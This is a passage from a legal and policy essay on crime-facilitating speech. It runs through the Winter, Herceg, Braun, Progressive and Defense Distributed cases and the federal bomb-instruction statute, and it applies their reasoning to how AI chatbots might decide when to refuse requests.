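The instructions in *Hit Man* worked as the author intended, but the plaintiffs in the Ninth Circuit case *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991) sued over a book they said was wrong. The two mushroom enthusiasts had relied on *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* to decide which wild mushrooms were safe to eat. Both became critically ill and needed liver transplants. The defendant, Putnam, was the book's American publisher. It had bought finished copies from a British company and had neither written nor edited the text.

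One of the plaintiffs' theories was strict liability, under which the maker of a defective product pays for injuries even if it was as careful as possible. The judges said that the paper and print of a book may be a product, but the ideas in it are not. The plaintiffs pointed out that courts treat aeronautical charts as products. The judges compared such a chart to a compass, and the mushroom guide to a book about how to use a compass. They added that software that fails to do its job might also count as a product, which could matter in suits over chatbots.

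The negligence claim in *Winter* failed because the Ninth Circuit held that a publisher has no duty to check the accuracy of its authors' statements. Other courts had already refused to impose this duty on the publishers of a metalworking book whose reader was hurt in an explosion, a diet book whose reader died, and a nursing textbook. The Ninth Circuit's *Sinai v. Mitchell Books* reached the same result for auto repair manuals. The Daily Journal reported that Judge Bruce Iwasaki in Los Angeles used similar reasoning to dismiss publishers from a suit over a property developer's memoir. The *Winter* plaintiffs also asked for a warning label, but the court reasoned that a publisher could not know what to warn about without doing the checking it had no duty to do.

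A model that misidentifies a mushroom for a user can cause the same kind of harm. The user and the developer both want a safe meal, so screening for bad motives is pointless. The developer has to make the answer accurate or have the model respond that it can't identify the mushroom.

The Fifth Circuit's *Herceg v. Hustler Magazine, Inc.* (1987) concerned an article that was accurate but dangerous. In 1981 *Hustler*, a pornographic magazine, described a form of self-asphyxiation that often kills people who try it. Troy D., a 14-year-old, died after reading the article and trying it. His mother and the friend who found his body sued, and a jury awarded them $182,000 in total on the theory that the article was incitement.

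The appeals judges reversed the award. An editor's note had told readers not to attempt the practice, and the two-page article contained at least ten warnings that it was dangerous or deadly. The judges said that no one could fairly read the article as advocating the practice, let alone inciting it. They also doubted that the *Brandenburg* test suits a magazine article, since incitement law grew out of a concern with crowds.

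Judge Edith Jones agreed with the result only because the plaintiffs had not properly appealed the dismissal of their other claims, such as negligence. She argued that adolescents, who made up a significant part of *Hustler*'s readership, may treat a warning as an invitation, and that the rest of the magazine encouraged readers to ignore sexual taboos. She wrote that no federal court had ever held that "death is a legitimate price to pay for freedom of speech".

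Jones was right that a warning's effect depends on the audience. The warnings in *Herceg* were at least part of the content, since they gave reasons and described deaths. The Fourth Circuit thought the brief disclaimers on *Hit Man* were there to titillate. If a chatbot gives full instructions for a serious crime, adding "for educational purposes only" does little to prevent harm, as with Paladin's disclaimers.

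### The "gun for hire" advertisement

In 1985 *Soldier of Fortune*, a magazine for mercenaries and military enthusiasts, ran a classified advertisement that began "GUN FOR HIRE". In it, Michael Savage described himself as a professional mercenary, mentioned bodyguard and courier work, and said he would consider all jobs. Bruce Gastwirth answered the ad because he wanted his business partner, Richard Braun, dead. That August, Savage and two other men ambushed Braun in his driveway, killing him and wounding his 16-year-old son, Michael.

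*Braun v. Soldier of Fortune* (Tatro, 1993), a critical note on the lawsuit that followed, reports Savage's testimony that he had only wanted legitimate work. He was getting almost 40 calls a week, nearly all about crimes such as murder and kidnapping, and only one call led to an offer of lawful work.

Braun's sons sued the magazine for negligence, so they did not have to prove that it intended anyone's death. They produced news reports linking its advertisements to convictions for murder, kidnapping and extortion. They also showed that law enforcement officials had contacted its editors at least twice. The magazine's president and two editors denied knowing of any such link. The editor who accepted Savage's advertisement said she had taken "gun for hire" to mean a bodyguard.

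The Eleventh Circuit, another federal appeals court, ruled for the sons in 1992. It used a formula that comes from Judge Learned Hand, under which a person is negligent if he fails to take a precaution when

*B* < *P* × *L*.

Here *B* is the burden of the precaution, *P* is the probability of harm without it, and *L* is how bad the harm would be. For example, if a $100 repair would remove a one-in-a-thousand chance of a $1 million injury, the expected loss is $1,000, and skipping the repair is negligent.

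The court narrowed this test to protect speech. A publisher does not have to investigate its advertisers and is liable only if the advertisement's wording alone makes a serious danger clearly identifiable. The trial judge had told the jurors to ignore hindsight and ask how a reasonable publisher would have read the advertisement at the time.

The jury awarded more than $12 million, which the trial judge reduced to $4,375,000. Judge Anderson noted in the appeal ruling that the jury had found malice as well as negligence. Of the final award, $2,375,000 compensated the sons and required only negligence. The other $2 million was punitive damages, which the jury instructions allowed only for malice or conscious indifference to the consequences.

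The same magazine had already won an almost identical case on appeal, *Eimann v. Soldier of Fortune* (1989). Robert Black had hired a man to kill his wife, Sandra, through an advertisement in which former marines offered to take on "high-risk assignments". The jury awarded $9.4 million. *Soldier of Misfortune*, a 1988 Los Angeles Times editorial on the verdict, asked whether the killer's airline, car-rental agency and gun shop were partly responsible too.

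The Fifth Circuit reversed the *Eimann* verdict because the advertisement was at most ambiguous. The jury instructions had allowed liability whenever someone could reasonably read an advertisement as an offer to commit crimes, and the judges feared that magazines would have to reject every ambiguous advertisement. The *Eimann* advertisement differed little from Savage's, which also listed lawful jobs. Tatro thinks the Eleventh Circuit decided wrongly and set a dangerous precedent.

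### Why courts resist negligence claims against publishers

Most judges in these cases worried about a chilling effect, in which people who fear lawsuits stop publishing lawful and useful material. Negligence claims are a particular worry because a jury decides, after someone has died, whether the publisher should have been more careful. The Fifth Circuit warned in *Herceg* that an article about crack cocaine or hang-gliding might lead to liability just as easily. It also feared that juries would judge the worth of speech by the majority's moral views.

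But carmakers also face negligence suits and still sell cars. Publishers differ because they often collect only a small part of the benefit of what they publish. Suppose an advertisement earns a magazine $200, is worth $5,000 to the people who find lawful work or workers through it, and carries a one-in-10,000 chance of causing a death. If a death again counts as a $10 million loss, the expected harm is $1,000, so publishing the advertisement does much more good than harm. But a magazine that would have to pay for the death expects to lose $800 and will turn the advertisement down. A carmaker can usually raise its prices to cover the risk, while a magazine can't charge everyone who benefits from the information in it.

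Jones replied in *Herceg* that a publisher can buy insurance, and that only one lawsuit had followed the *Hustler* article. Shapiro and Olson argue in *Advertiser Liability* that negligence alone should not be enough for liability, and that a publisher should pay only when an advertisement promotes a likelihood of lawless conduct that creates a substantial risk of serious bodily harm. The Supreme Court declined to review *Braun* in January 1993, and the American Journalism Review described the case as a concern for many journalists.

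The chilling effect is an argument against making publishers pay damages for careless speech, but it gives a developer no reason to avoid asking whether an answer would be careless. Hand's formula makes the same comparison as the arithmetic of over-refusal if *B* is the loss to lawful users from a refusal and *P* × *L* is the expected harm from an answer. However, a developer setting its own threshold can count the benefits to everyone, including users who pay nothing, though it may not do so while families are suing it.

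The table shows which facts did most to separate the outcomes.

| Case | Publication | Facts that mattered most | Result for the publisher |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Rice* | Contract-killing manual | Conceded purpose of helping criminals, full instructions, encouragement, little lawful use | Lost the appeal, then settled |
| *Winter* | Mushroom guide | Lawful subject, honest error, no duty to check facts | Won |
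| *Herceg* | Article on a deadly practice | Repeated warnings, no urging | Won on appeal |
| *Eimann* | "High-risk assignments" advertisement | Ambiguous wording | Won on appeal |
| *Braun* | "Gun for hire" advertisement | Danger clear from the wording, no investigation needed | Lost |

### Features a refusal rule could use

Specificity is the most obvious feature to borrow from *Rice*, but *Herceg* shows that it needs care. The plaintiffs there complained that the *Hustler* article contained unnecessary detail. The Fifth Circuit answered that anyone who understands what the practice is already knows roughly how to do it. The detail therefore gave little uplift, which is how much a source adds to a person's ability to do harm. A model's decision to refuse should likewise depend less on how long or gruesome an answer is than on how much work it would save a criminal. For example, two sentences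 that solve the hardest step in making a weapon could be very dangerous, unlike a history of a famous poisoning whose horrible details help nobody.

Encouragement is easier to deal with, because lawful users rarely need a chatbot to urge them toward a crime. Fiction is an exception, since a villain who urges another character to kill isn't addressing the user. But some of *Hit Man* is written as stories from a killer's career, and a story that tells "you" step by step how to carry out a murder works as a manual. A lack of encouragement is weak evidence of safety, because dry instructions work just as well for someone who has already decided to commit the crime.

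Much of *Hit Man* was advice on concealment, though the Fourth Circuit did not treat this as a separate factor. A developer has good reason to treat it as one, because most lawful uses of information about crime don't involve escaping the police. For example, a homeowner may want to know how burglars get in but doesn't need to know how they avoid leaving evidence.

There are exceptions, such as McHugh, the journalist who asked ChatGPT how a hired killer might avoid detection. Volokh gives others: encryption can frustrate the police but also protects ordinary messages, and both honest taxpayers and cheats want to avoid audits. It therefore matters what the user would be hiding. Helping to hide a violent crime should count heavily against giving an answer, but helping someone keep their address from an abusive ex-partner should not.

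The last feature is whether people with lawful purposes would plausibly make the request as the user has framed it. It is better to ask who would need the answer in that form than whether anyone can imagine a lawful purpose for it, because Paladin's lawyers could imagine several for its manual. A novelist might ask for a scene in which a detective works out what a hired killer did wrong, and also for a working checklist for entering an occupied house and leaving no trace. She doesn't need the checklist to work, but a killer does, so the model can write the scene and leave out the checklist.

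The narrow rule in *Braun* suggests looking at the wording of the request. A developer can't investigate every user, just as a magazine can't investigate every advertiser, but its model reads every request. The calls Savage received also show that wording can attract a very different mix of people from the one its author had in mind. If a developer finds that a certain phrasing comes mostly from people planning crimes, it can have its model treat that phrasing with more suspicion, even if the words have an innocent meaning.

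Judging lawful purposes also carries the risk that Levine complained of. A model might find no legitimate use in subjects its developers consider disgusting, and refuse curious people because of someone else's taste. One safeguard is to require the developer to name the likely lawful askers and say what each would lose from a refusal. The novelist would lose very little if the model refused a request like the murder checklist. If it refused to explain how investigators identify contract killers, she and many other people would lose a useful answer, much of which a killer could learn from a crime documentary.

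## The federal bomb-making statute: teaching the public and teaching a known person

Because Paladin had conceded that it wanted to help criminals, the Fourth Circuit never had to decide how much a publisher must know about its readers' plans. In 1999 Congress answered a version of that question for one subject, instructions for bombs. The law, 18 U.S.C. § 842(p), covers teaching people to make or use explosives, destructive devices or weapons of mass destruction, and distributing information on how to do so. It creates two offenses:

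- The intent offense, in paragraph (2)(A), applies to anyone who spreads such information, to the public or to one person, with the intent that it serve a federal crime of violence.
- The knowledge offense, in paragraph (2)(B), applies to anyone who gives it to a person while knowing that this person intends to use it for such a crime.

A chemistry teacher who explains to her class why certain compounds explode commits neither offense, even if she realizes that a student might misuse the lesson. But if a student tells her he wants to blow up his old school and she explains how to build the bomb, she probably commits the knowledge offense, even if she hopes he will drop the idea.

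Either offense carries up to 20 years in prison, even if no one builds a bomb. *Bomb-Making Online* (2003), a Congressional Research Service briefing for Congress, notes that the law applies to companies as well as individuals, and that a court might extend the ban to advice on finding ingredients or escaping afterwards.

### Why Congress wrote two offenses

In April 1995 a truck bomb killed 168 people in Oklahoma City. Within hours, someone had posted instructions for a similar bomb on the internet. Senator Dianne Feinstein proposed a ban on spreading such information. The Senate approved the ban, but House and Senate negotiators replaced it with an order for a study.

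The U.S. Department of Justice (1997) carried out the study and found that bomb-making instructions were easy to get. One website led to more than 110 texts, and a quick search of the Library of Congress turned up at least 50 publications. Some of these were for farmers clearing rocks or engineers building roads. In a Kansas case, a suspect told investigators he had built his bomb from information in a *Reader's Digest* article about the hunt for another bomber.

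The department still saw a gap in the law. Helping with a crime usually counts as aiding and abetting only if somebody goes on to commit it. A bookseller could therefore sell a bomb manual to a customer who had announced an attack, and escape liability for aiding and abetting if the police caught the customer in time.

Feinstein's draft would have punished anyone who "intends or knows" that the information will be used for crime. The department thought the word "knows" could make the draft too broad, because nearly every publisher of such material knows that some unidentified reader may misuse it. It also thought the word could make the draft too narrow, since a bookseller can rarely be practically certain, as legal knowledge requires, that a customer will carry out his plan.

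The solution was to ask what the bookseller knows about the customer's current intentions. If the customer says he wants the manual for bombing a courthouse, the bookseller can hardly doubt that he has stated that intention, even if he seems unlikely to act on it. The department thought it should be enough for the bookseller to be aware of a "high probability" that the customer intends to commit a crime.

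This version is also less likely to discourage lawful speech. If publishers could go to prison because some unknown reader might build a bomb, they could protect themselves only by withdrawing the book. But a bookseller who learns of one customer's plan can refuse that customer and keep selling to everyone else. The department considered a looser standard, "reasonable cause to believe" that the recipient will use the information for crime, but worried that it would frighten publishers who knew of suspicious people in their audience.

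The law professor Kent Greenawalt, whom the department quoted at length, had doubts about punishing speakers for knowing that a listener plans a crime. A speaker might believe the information is also useful to the listener for other purposes. People might also keep quiet when there is only a modest chance of criminal use, because they don't trust prosecutors and jurors to judge probabilities well. The department admitted that the question was "far from certain" but expected a narrow law to survive a constitutional challenge.

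Some precedent supported it. In 1972, for example, the Fifth Circuit had upheld the convictions of militants who taught a group to make explosives for "the coming revolution". The Congressional Research Service groups this ruling with drug and tax cases like those the Fourth Circuit cited in *Rice*. Congress adopted most of the department's wording, limited it to federal crimes of violence, and passed it with little comment as part of a bill to compensate the company Kerr-McGee.

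### A website and a private chat

In *United States v. Austin* (2002), prosecutors charged Sherman Austin, an anarchist whose website carried a bomb-making guide, with the intent offense. Volokh reports that Austin pleaded guilty and admitted that he posted the information intending to help people make bombs.

David Touretzky, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, then posted a copy of the same guide. He described himself as a Republican with only contempt for Austin's politics, and said he wanted the public to see the guide so they could examine the law and how the government had used it. Touretzky's copy was as useful to a would-be bomber as Austin's, but only Austin had the intent that the law punishes.

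*United States v. Smith* (2020) began with private messages from Jarrett Smith, a 24-year-old soldier at Fort Riley, Kansas. According to *Soldier at Fort Riley Charged with Distributing Instructions for Bombs* (U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Kansas, 2019), he told an undercover investigator in August 2019 that he was looking for "radicals" like himself. On September 20 he gave an undercover FBI employee instructions for an explosive device and a recipe for improvised napalm.

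The Associated Press reported that the undercover agent asked Smith whether there was anyone in Texas to target, and that Smith answered "Beto", apparently meaning the politician Beto O'Rourke. At the plea hearing in February 2020, the judge asked Smith whether he had provided the information intending the recipient to use it, and Smith said yes. That August the judge sentenced him to 30 months in prison. His lawyer had asked for 15 months, but the recommended range for a first offender like Smith started at 30, according to Army Times' *Satanist ex-soldier sentenced to 2 years in bomb plot* (2020).

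The U.S. District Court, District of Kansas' *Indictment* (2019) charged both explosives counts under the intent offense, even though the knowledge offense seems to fit Smith's answers to one person who had talked about an attack. This is probably because that person was an FBI employee who never meant to bomb anyone. The knowledge offense requires the speaker to know that the recipient intends a crime, and Smith couldn't know that because it wasn't true. The intent offense concerns Smith's own intent, which was real regardless of who was reading his messages.

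The Washington Times (2019) reported that, according to the criminal complaint, Smith admitted giving instructions to people who told him their intentions. If some of them were serious, those conversations would closely fit the knowledge offense. A chatbot that answered the same people would also have been told their plans, though it would not have sought out radicals.

### Training a terrorist group and encouraging illegal immigration

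Another federal law bans "material support" for foreign groups that the government has designated as terrorist organizations. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the plaintiffs wanted to teach members of the Kurdistan Workers' Party, one of these groups, to use international law to settle disputes peacefully. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that the government could ban even this teaching. The government only had to show that the teachers knew whom they were teaching, not that they wanted to help with violence.

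Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that helping a group with peaceful activities can free its resources for violence and make it look legitimate, and that the group might use negotiations to buy time. Justice Stephen Breyer dissented, arguing that the government had not shown how teaching people to petition the United Nations would lead to terrorism. He would have required proof that the speaker knew or intended that the help would further terrorist acts.

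The majority limited its ruling to help given in coordination with a foreign terrorist group or under its direction. People could still independently praise the group or argue its case. Roberts also said the Court was not suggesting that Congress could apply the same ban to support for domestic organizations.

This case should have little influence on a general refusal rule. An AI company that knew it was serving a designated group might have to stop for legal reasons, even if the group only wanted help with a press release. But a model can still help most people who have bad plans with tasks that don't further those plans. For example, it can give a soup recipe to a man who has just asked how to poison his wife, as long as the recipe wouldn't help him poison her.

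*United States v. Hansen* (2023) concerned a law against encouraging or inducing a noncitizen to enter or stay in the country illegally. Helaman Hansen had persuaded hundreds of noncitizens to pay him for a nonexistent path to citizenship through "adult adoption". He argued that the law was invalid because it also covered much innocent speech. In an earlier case about the same law, the Ninth Circuit had worried that it would cover a loving grandmother who tells her grandson, "I encourage you to stay".

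The Supreme Court upheld the law 7–2 by reading it narrowly. Justice Amy Coney Barrett wrote that "encourages or induces" has a specialized meaning in criminal law and covers only solicitation and facilitation. Solicitation means intentionally urging someone to commit a particular unlawful act, and facilitation means helping with such an act in order to bring it about. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson objected in dissent that the majority had rewritten the law to save it, and that ordinary people who read it would still be afraid to speak.

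A few years earlier, in *Crowd-Checking Forthcoming Amicus Brief on the Solicitation Exception in U.S. v. Sineneng-Smith*, Volokh had argued for a similar reading, in which solicitation differs from abstract advocacy by being more specific. Telling someone to hire a certain smuggler and cross at a certain place is solicitation even if the crossing is months away, unlike telling the public that immigration laws are unjust. Volokh also suggested that explaining the likely consequences of an act doesn't count as encouraging it, as when a lawyer tells a client that prosecution for overstaying a visa is unlikely. A model that gives a visa holder the same information is likewise not urging him to break the law.

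The majority in *Hansen* read an intent requirement into the immigration law, so it did not decide whether the government may punish a helper who knows of a crime but does not want it.

### Volokh's three conditions

In 2005 Volokh proposed a rule for all crime-facilitating speech. Speech that substantially facilitates crime would lose First Amendment protection if it met any one of these conditions:

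- The speaker says it to a few people who he knows are likely to use it to commit a crime or escape punishment.
- It has virtually no noncriminal uses, even if the speaker publishes it widely.
- It facilitates extraordinarily serious harm, such as a nuclear or biological attack.

Volokh was confident about the condition for known listeners and more tentative about the other two. He worried that one ban would lead to the next and that courts would misjudge which speech has no lawful use.

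He explains the condition for known listeners with a story about a retired burglar. A friend planning a break-in asks the burglar how to disable a certain alarm. The burglar tells him not to break in because it is too dangerous, and says he doesn't want a share of the money. But he explains the method anyway, out of friendship.

The retired burglar knows about the crime but doesn't intend it. He may hope it never happens, if only because the police might trace the advice to him. Volokh would still punish him as if he wanted the break-in, because his advice helps just as much and is almost useless to anyone but a criminal. American law was divided on this when Volokh wrote. In Indiana, for instance, knowingly helping was enough to make someone an accomplice, while Texas required intent.

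A chatbot that explains an alarm to a self-declared burglar is in much the same position as the retired burglar in the story, since nobody supposes that its developer wants the break-in to happen.

Volokh recognizes that knowingly helping with a petty offense may not deserve punishment. His examples are warning a friend who always speeds about a police trap, and showing a friend how to set up a program for illegal music downloads. He would leave these cases to the good sense of prosecutors and legislators. Developers can similarly choose to let a model help a user who says he plans to sneak his own popcorn into a cinema, even though he has said he intends to break a rule.

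Volokh's main examples of speech with virtually no lawful use are other people's social security numbers and computer passwords. A newspaper might print stolen numbers to prove a company's security is bad, but printing only the first few digits would prove it nearly as well. Suppressing such facts can also work, because often only a few people know them, whereas general knowledge about drugs or encryption will stay on some website whatever the government does.

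This condition is narrow. *Hit Man* would probably keep its protection under Volokh's rule, because most of its readers were merely curious. Ordinary bomb-making instructions on a public website would probably be protected too, because they have lawful readers and cannot cause harm on the scale of a nuclear attack. Volokh's rule therefore fits the knowledge offense in § 842(p) much better than the intent offense that Austin admitted.

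### Why Volokh distrusts purpose tests for publications

Few people who publish dangerous information want strangers to commit crimes. Volokh thinks Paladin mostly wanted to make money, and would have preferred that no reader kill anyone, if only to avoid lawsuits. Others want to expose a flaw, entertain readers or, like Touretzky, protest against censorship. Someone who does want readers to commit crimes can claim any of these motives, so a jury often has to guess which motive is real.

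The best evidence of an author's purpose is often the author's politics. Volokh imagines someone who wants a drug legalized and writes about how easy it is to make, to show that the ban is futile. A jury could take the writer's earlier praise of the drug as proof that he meant the article to help drug makers. A biochemist who writes about drug production might therefore never say publicly that the law should change. Jurors also tend to assume the worst about people they disagree with, which Volokh suspects helped convict the socialist Eugene Debs over a speech against the draft during the First World War.

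Volokh also doubts that purpose matters much once a text is public. He compares two reporters who reveal that the government has secretly demanded someone's library records. One regrets that the article may help a suspect escape, while the other secretly hopes it will, because he thinks the government should not investigate people's reading. The articles do the same harm and inform the public equally well, so the reporters differ only in how much blame they deserve. Volokh thinks juries would misjudge this too often to justify a purpose test.

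The Justice Department answered that prosecutors have to prove purpose beyond a reasonable doubt, and that this protects most publishers. The requirement reduces wrongful convictions, but a biochemist deciding what to publish will also worry about being investigated and tried.

The argument for considering purpose is stronger when the help is continuing. Someone who wants an attack to succeed will look for willing people, answer their follow-up questions and correct their mistakes, so their purpose will soon affect the advice they give. Smith, for example, warned the investigator to be careful with a fully armed device. Volokh's objections are strongest for finished publications, which do the same harm whatever their authors wanted, and these are what he mainly had in mind.

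British law depends less on purpose. Section 58 of the Terrorism Act 2000 makes it a crime to collect, record or possess information of a kind likely to be useful to a terrorist, or, since 2019, to view it online, without a reasonable excuse. Prosecutors do not have to prove a terrorist aim. Sections 44 to 46 of the Serious Crime Act 2007, which apply in England, Wales and Northern Ireland, are closer to § 842(p). Section 44 covers people who intend to encourage or assist a crime. Section 45 covers those who believe that the crime will happen and that their act will help, and section 46 covers those who believe that one or more of several crimes will happen but are not sure which. All three sections apply even if nobody commits the crime, though a defendant can argue that he acted reasonably. The retired burglar would probably be guilty under section 45 if he believed his friend would go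 through with the break-in.

### When a model "knows" a user's plan

It is unsettled whether a court would treat a developer as knowing everything its model reads. A refusal rule can avoid this question by relying on what the conversation shows. If a human expert reading the same messages would realize that the user intends a crime, the model should respond as if that intent were known.

The probability needed for a refusal can be much lower than the "high probability" in the Justice Department's report. Suppose 1,000 users say that they want to hurt a roommate and ask which poisons are hard to detect, and only 50 of them mean it. No jury should convict someone for knowing a user's plan when the chance that the user meant it was only 5%. But there are 19 other users for each serious one, so refusing is right if the extra harm from answering a serious user is more than 19 times the benefit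 of answering one of the others. That is almost certainly true for poison, because people who are joking or testing the model lose very little when it refuses.

The "reasonable cause to believe" standard is therefore a better starting point for a model than it was for a criminal law. The department worried that publishers would withdraw a book from everyone because of a few suspicious readers. A model answers one person at a time, so it can refuse a user who has announced a plan and still answer the next person who asks the same question.

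A user's statement that they plan to commit a crime is usually the strongest sign of criminal intent. An admission should count for more than a denial, because lawful users seldom gain anything by claiming to plan a crime, while criminals have an obvious reason to claim an innocent purpose. The model still has to read the admission in context, since "I'm going to kill my brother" may only express annoyance, and a novelist may write a murderer's plans in the first person.

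A named target makes a plan more concrete. In a charge that prosecutors later dropped, the grand jury accused Smith of describing a plan to attack a particular home in Michigan and recommending a device for getting in. But people also name others because they are afraid of them. A woman who names her ex-husband and asks how he could track her phone is probably trying to stop him. The decision to refuse should depend on whether the answer would help the user act against the person named. When the same facts would help both a stalker and a victim, the model can explain how to find and remove a tracker without explaining how to hide one.

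Earlier messages can change the meaning of an ordinary question. Asking how long a neighbor's alarm takes to alert the police looks more like planning a burglary after a message about the neighbor's jewelry. The connection weakens as more time or conversation separates the messages. Someone who raged about his boss on Monday and asks about drain cleaner on Thursday is most likely asking because his drain is blocked.

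Volokh's warning about political opinions also applies here. A user who has defended anarchism or called for the legalization of drugs has not revealed a plan to commit a crime, and a model that became more suspicious of him would make the mistake Volokh expects from juries. Users would also learn to hide their views before asking about chemistry.

Some signs of criminal intent are false. The FBI employee who talked to Smith had no bomb plot, and safety testers regularly pose as criminals when they send models requests. Refusing these requests does almost no harm, and the testers usually hope for a refusal. Reporting a user to the police on the same evidence could seriously harm an innocent person, so a developer needs much better evidence to report a user than to refuse a request.

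Users can also take back a stated plan. Someone who says "just kidding" after a refusal may be telling the truth, but a person with a real plan has good reason to say the same thing. Within the same conversation, the model can reasonably give the retraction little weight if the request is dangerous. If the user opens a new chat and leaves out the plan, the request will look like an ordinary question from a stranger to a model with no memory of the first chat.

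## Weapon designs: the hydrogen bomb article and the 3D-printed gun files

In 1979 a federal judge in Wisconsin stopped a magazine from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb, relying mostly on how much harm such a bomb could do. The article's author did not want to help anyone build a weapon and knew of no reader who planned to. The federal bomb-making law, by contrast, depends on what a speaker wants or knows.

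### The Progressive's article

*The Progressive*, a political magazine in Madison, Wisconsin, asked a freelance writer, Howard Morland, to explain how a hydrogen bomb works. He and his editors said that everything in the article was already public, and that printing it would show Americans that government secrecy did little to protect them. In February 1979 the managing editor sent the draft to the Department of Energy and asked it to check the technical details. Officials answered that much of the draft was secret under the Atomic Energy Act and offered to help rewrite those parts. The magazine refused, and the government sued.

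The government wanted a prior restraint, an order that forbids publication in advance, which American courts presume to be unconstitutional. In 1931 the Supreme Court suggested that the government could block publication of troopships' sailing dates in wartime. But in 1971 the Court refused to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of decisions about the Vietnam War. In *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979), Judge Warren wrote that, to his knowledge, no American court had ever restrained a publication in this way.

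He issued the order anyway, on March 26, because of what he called the "disparity of risk". A mistaken ruling against the magazine would seriously infringe its freedom but could be corrected later, while a mistaken ruling against the government might "pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all".

Warren also thought the order would do the public little harm. The government wanted to delete only certain technical passages, and he saw no plausible reason why people needed them to debate nuclear policy. The magazine's editor, Erwin Knoll, saw greater harm. He told MPR (1979), Minnesota's public radio network, that the order also barred him from confirming or denying what other publications had printed, which made it hard to explain the case in public.

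### Why the size of the harm decided the case

There was almost no evidence of bad intent. Knoll said he was "totally convinced" that the article would benefit the United States, and Warren called the magazine's campaign for public knowledge laudable. But under the Atomic Energy Act, it was enough that the publishers had "reason to believe" the information would injure the country or give a foreign nation an advantage, even if they had no bad purpose.

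The case for imminence was also weak, although Warren described the harm as "direct, immediate and irreparable", a standard he drew from two justices' views in the Pentagon Papers case. He was concerned that a medium-size country might develop a hydrogen bomb sooner, but that country would still need a large, sophisticated industry and a team of talented scientists. "One does not build a hydrogen bomb in the basement," he wrote. The only immediate loss would have been the secret, which nobody could take back after publication.

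As for likelihood, Warren wrote that the article "could possibly" help such a country avoid approaches that don't work. He had some grounds for this, since only five countries had the bomb 26 years after the first American test, and the physicist Hans Bethe had stated in an affidavit that the article's design concepts were not in the public literature. But Warren did not name a country that was likely to use the article or estimate the chance that one would. Volokh doubts that the danger was serious, because a country with enough industry to build a hydrogen bomb probably also has scientists who could work out the design.

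The size of that small chance matters a great deal. Suppose a nuclear attack would kill 10 million people. If the article raised the probability of an attack by one in 100,000, the expected toll is 100 deaths, far too many to justify printing a few technical passages. If it raised the probability by one in 10 billion, the expected toll is a thousandth of a death, and the magazine should have gone ahead. Warren's opinion gives no way to choose between these figures. He based his decision on the scale of the worst outcome, much as the Court had in *Dennis*, where the feared outcome was a Communist revolution.

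The *Milwaukee Sentinel* sent a reporter, Joe Manning, to look for the same material in public libraries, and printed what he put together. It also emerged that the government had mistakenly declassified two reports on hydrogen bombs and left them on the open shelves of a library at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory. In June 1979, Warren refused to lift the order in *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* He reasoned that the published articles contained scattered, speculative hints, while Morland had written one accurate and detailed account. He could not tell whether foreign scientists or spies had seen the two reports.

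According to MTSU's *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.)*, other newspapers then published the information, the government gave up its case, and *The Progressive* printed the article in November. The article had been meant for the May issue, so the order delayed publication by about six months. The lawsuit had drawn reporters to the subject, as the suit over *Hit Man* later drew readers to that manual. The appeals court dismissed the case, and no higher court ruled on Warren's reasoning.

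### Volokh's argument for saying so openly

Volokh's exception for extraordinarily serious harm would still allow some restrictions of this kind. Free speech rules developed around ordinary dangers, including murder, and he doubts that they can handle dangers thousands of times greater. He also expects judges to permit such restrictions whatever scholars think, so he argues that they should be open about the reason and explicitly require extraordinary harm, "on the magnitude of tens of thousands of deaths in one incident".

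His concern is how later courts will use the ruling. One that rests on the risk of tens of thousands of deaths is much harder to cite against a book on lock-picking than one that rests on a broader theory. A judge could instead have stopped Morland's article on the ground that instructions are conduct rather than speech, or that scientific writing deserves less protection than political writing, but either theory would also cover a chemistry textbook or a paper about a software flaw. An intent test would not cover Morland if judges applied it honestly. If they stretched it to treat knowledge of a danger as a kind of intent, it would cover nearly everyone who publishes dual-use information.

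The exception would cover information but not advocacy. Volokh doubts that persuasive writing has much influence on whether a government or terrorist group decides to build such weapons. He also leaves the likelihood of harm out of the test, because he thinks courts can't estimate it well enough to be useful. This is more candid than calling a distant danger immediate, but a court using the test could still ban information that had almost no chance of hurting anyone.

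Volokh concedes that the exception has "serious definitional problems". He cites an article about gaps in security at nuclear power plants, which might help a saboteur but might also get the gaps closed. He also cites a 2001 mouse virus paper that advanced science and alerted governments to a threat, but also made the threat worse. If nobody may explain how terrorists could misuse certain laboratory equipment, voters can't easily judge whether shops should be free to sell it. Secrecy might even hinder people working on defenses more than it hinders attackers. He thinks the exception would almost certainly suppress some valuable speech.

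The number is also less precise than it looks, because the same information could contribute to an attack that kills 50 people or 50,000, depending on the attacker's skill and luck. Volokh's exception also leaves out designs that contribute to thousands of separate killings, such as gun designs, since he counts deaths in a single incident.

### The gun files

Cody Wilson founded Defense Distributed, a Texas gun group, in 2012. According to *Is Code Protected Speech?* (von Sohsten, 2026), the group aimed to make the state's power to regulate guns technologically irrelevant. In May 2013 it released files for the Liberator, a single-shot plastic pistol that people could make with a 3D printer. McHugh reports that the files were downloaded more than 100,000 times within a few days. The State Department ordered Wilson to remove them, on the theory that posting them online amounted to exporting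 weapons data to foreigners without a license.

Defense Distributed sued in 2015. The following year the Fifth Circuit refused to let the files go back online while the case continued. Von Sohsten explains that the majority reasoned that nobody could recall the files after their release, whereas a delay would harm the group's rights only temporarily. Warren had relied on the same disparity of risk in the hydrogen bomb case. A dissenting judge objected that the government was getting a prior restraint merely by invoking national security.

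The Fifth Circuit did not decide whether the files were protected speech, and the government then settled. *3D Gun Legality After Defense Distributed Settlement, Ruling* (Wilbanks, 2018) reports that the agreement of June 29, 2018 allowed Defense Distributed to publish its files online from August 1. The State Department gave formal approval in a letter of July 27, *Directorate of Defense Trade Controls Approval of Certain Files for Public Release* (2018). A State Department spokesman said the Justice Department had advised settling because the government would probably have lost on First Amendment grounds.

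New Jersey's attorney general had threatened to sue Defense Distributed that July. In November the state made it a crime to give an unlicensed person in New Jersey digital instructions that can program a 3D printer to make a gun or gun part. The company challenged the law as a restriction on speech.

Such guns have since become a more serious concern. McHugh cites federal figures showing that the number of guns without serial numbers ("ghost guns") used in crimes rose from 1,629 in 2017 to 27,490 in 2023. Many ghost guns come from kits, so the figures do not measure the effect of the files. But Luigi Mangione has admitted using a 3D-printed ghost gun to kill the chief executive of UnitedHealthcare in 2024.

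### Is code speech?

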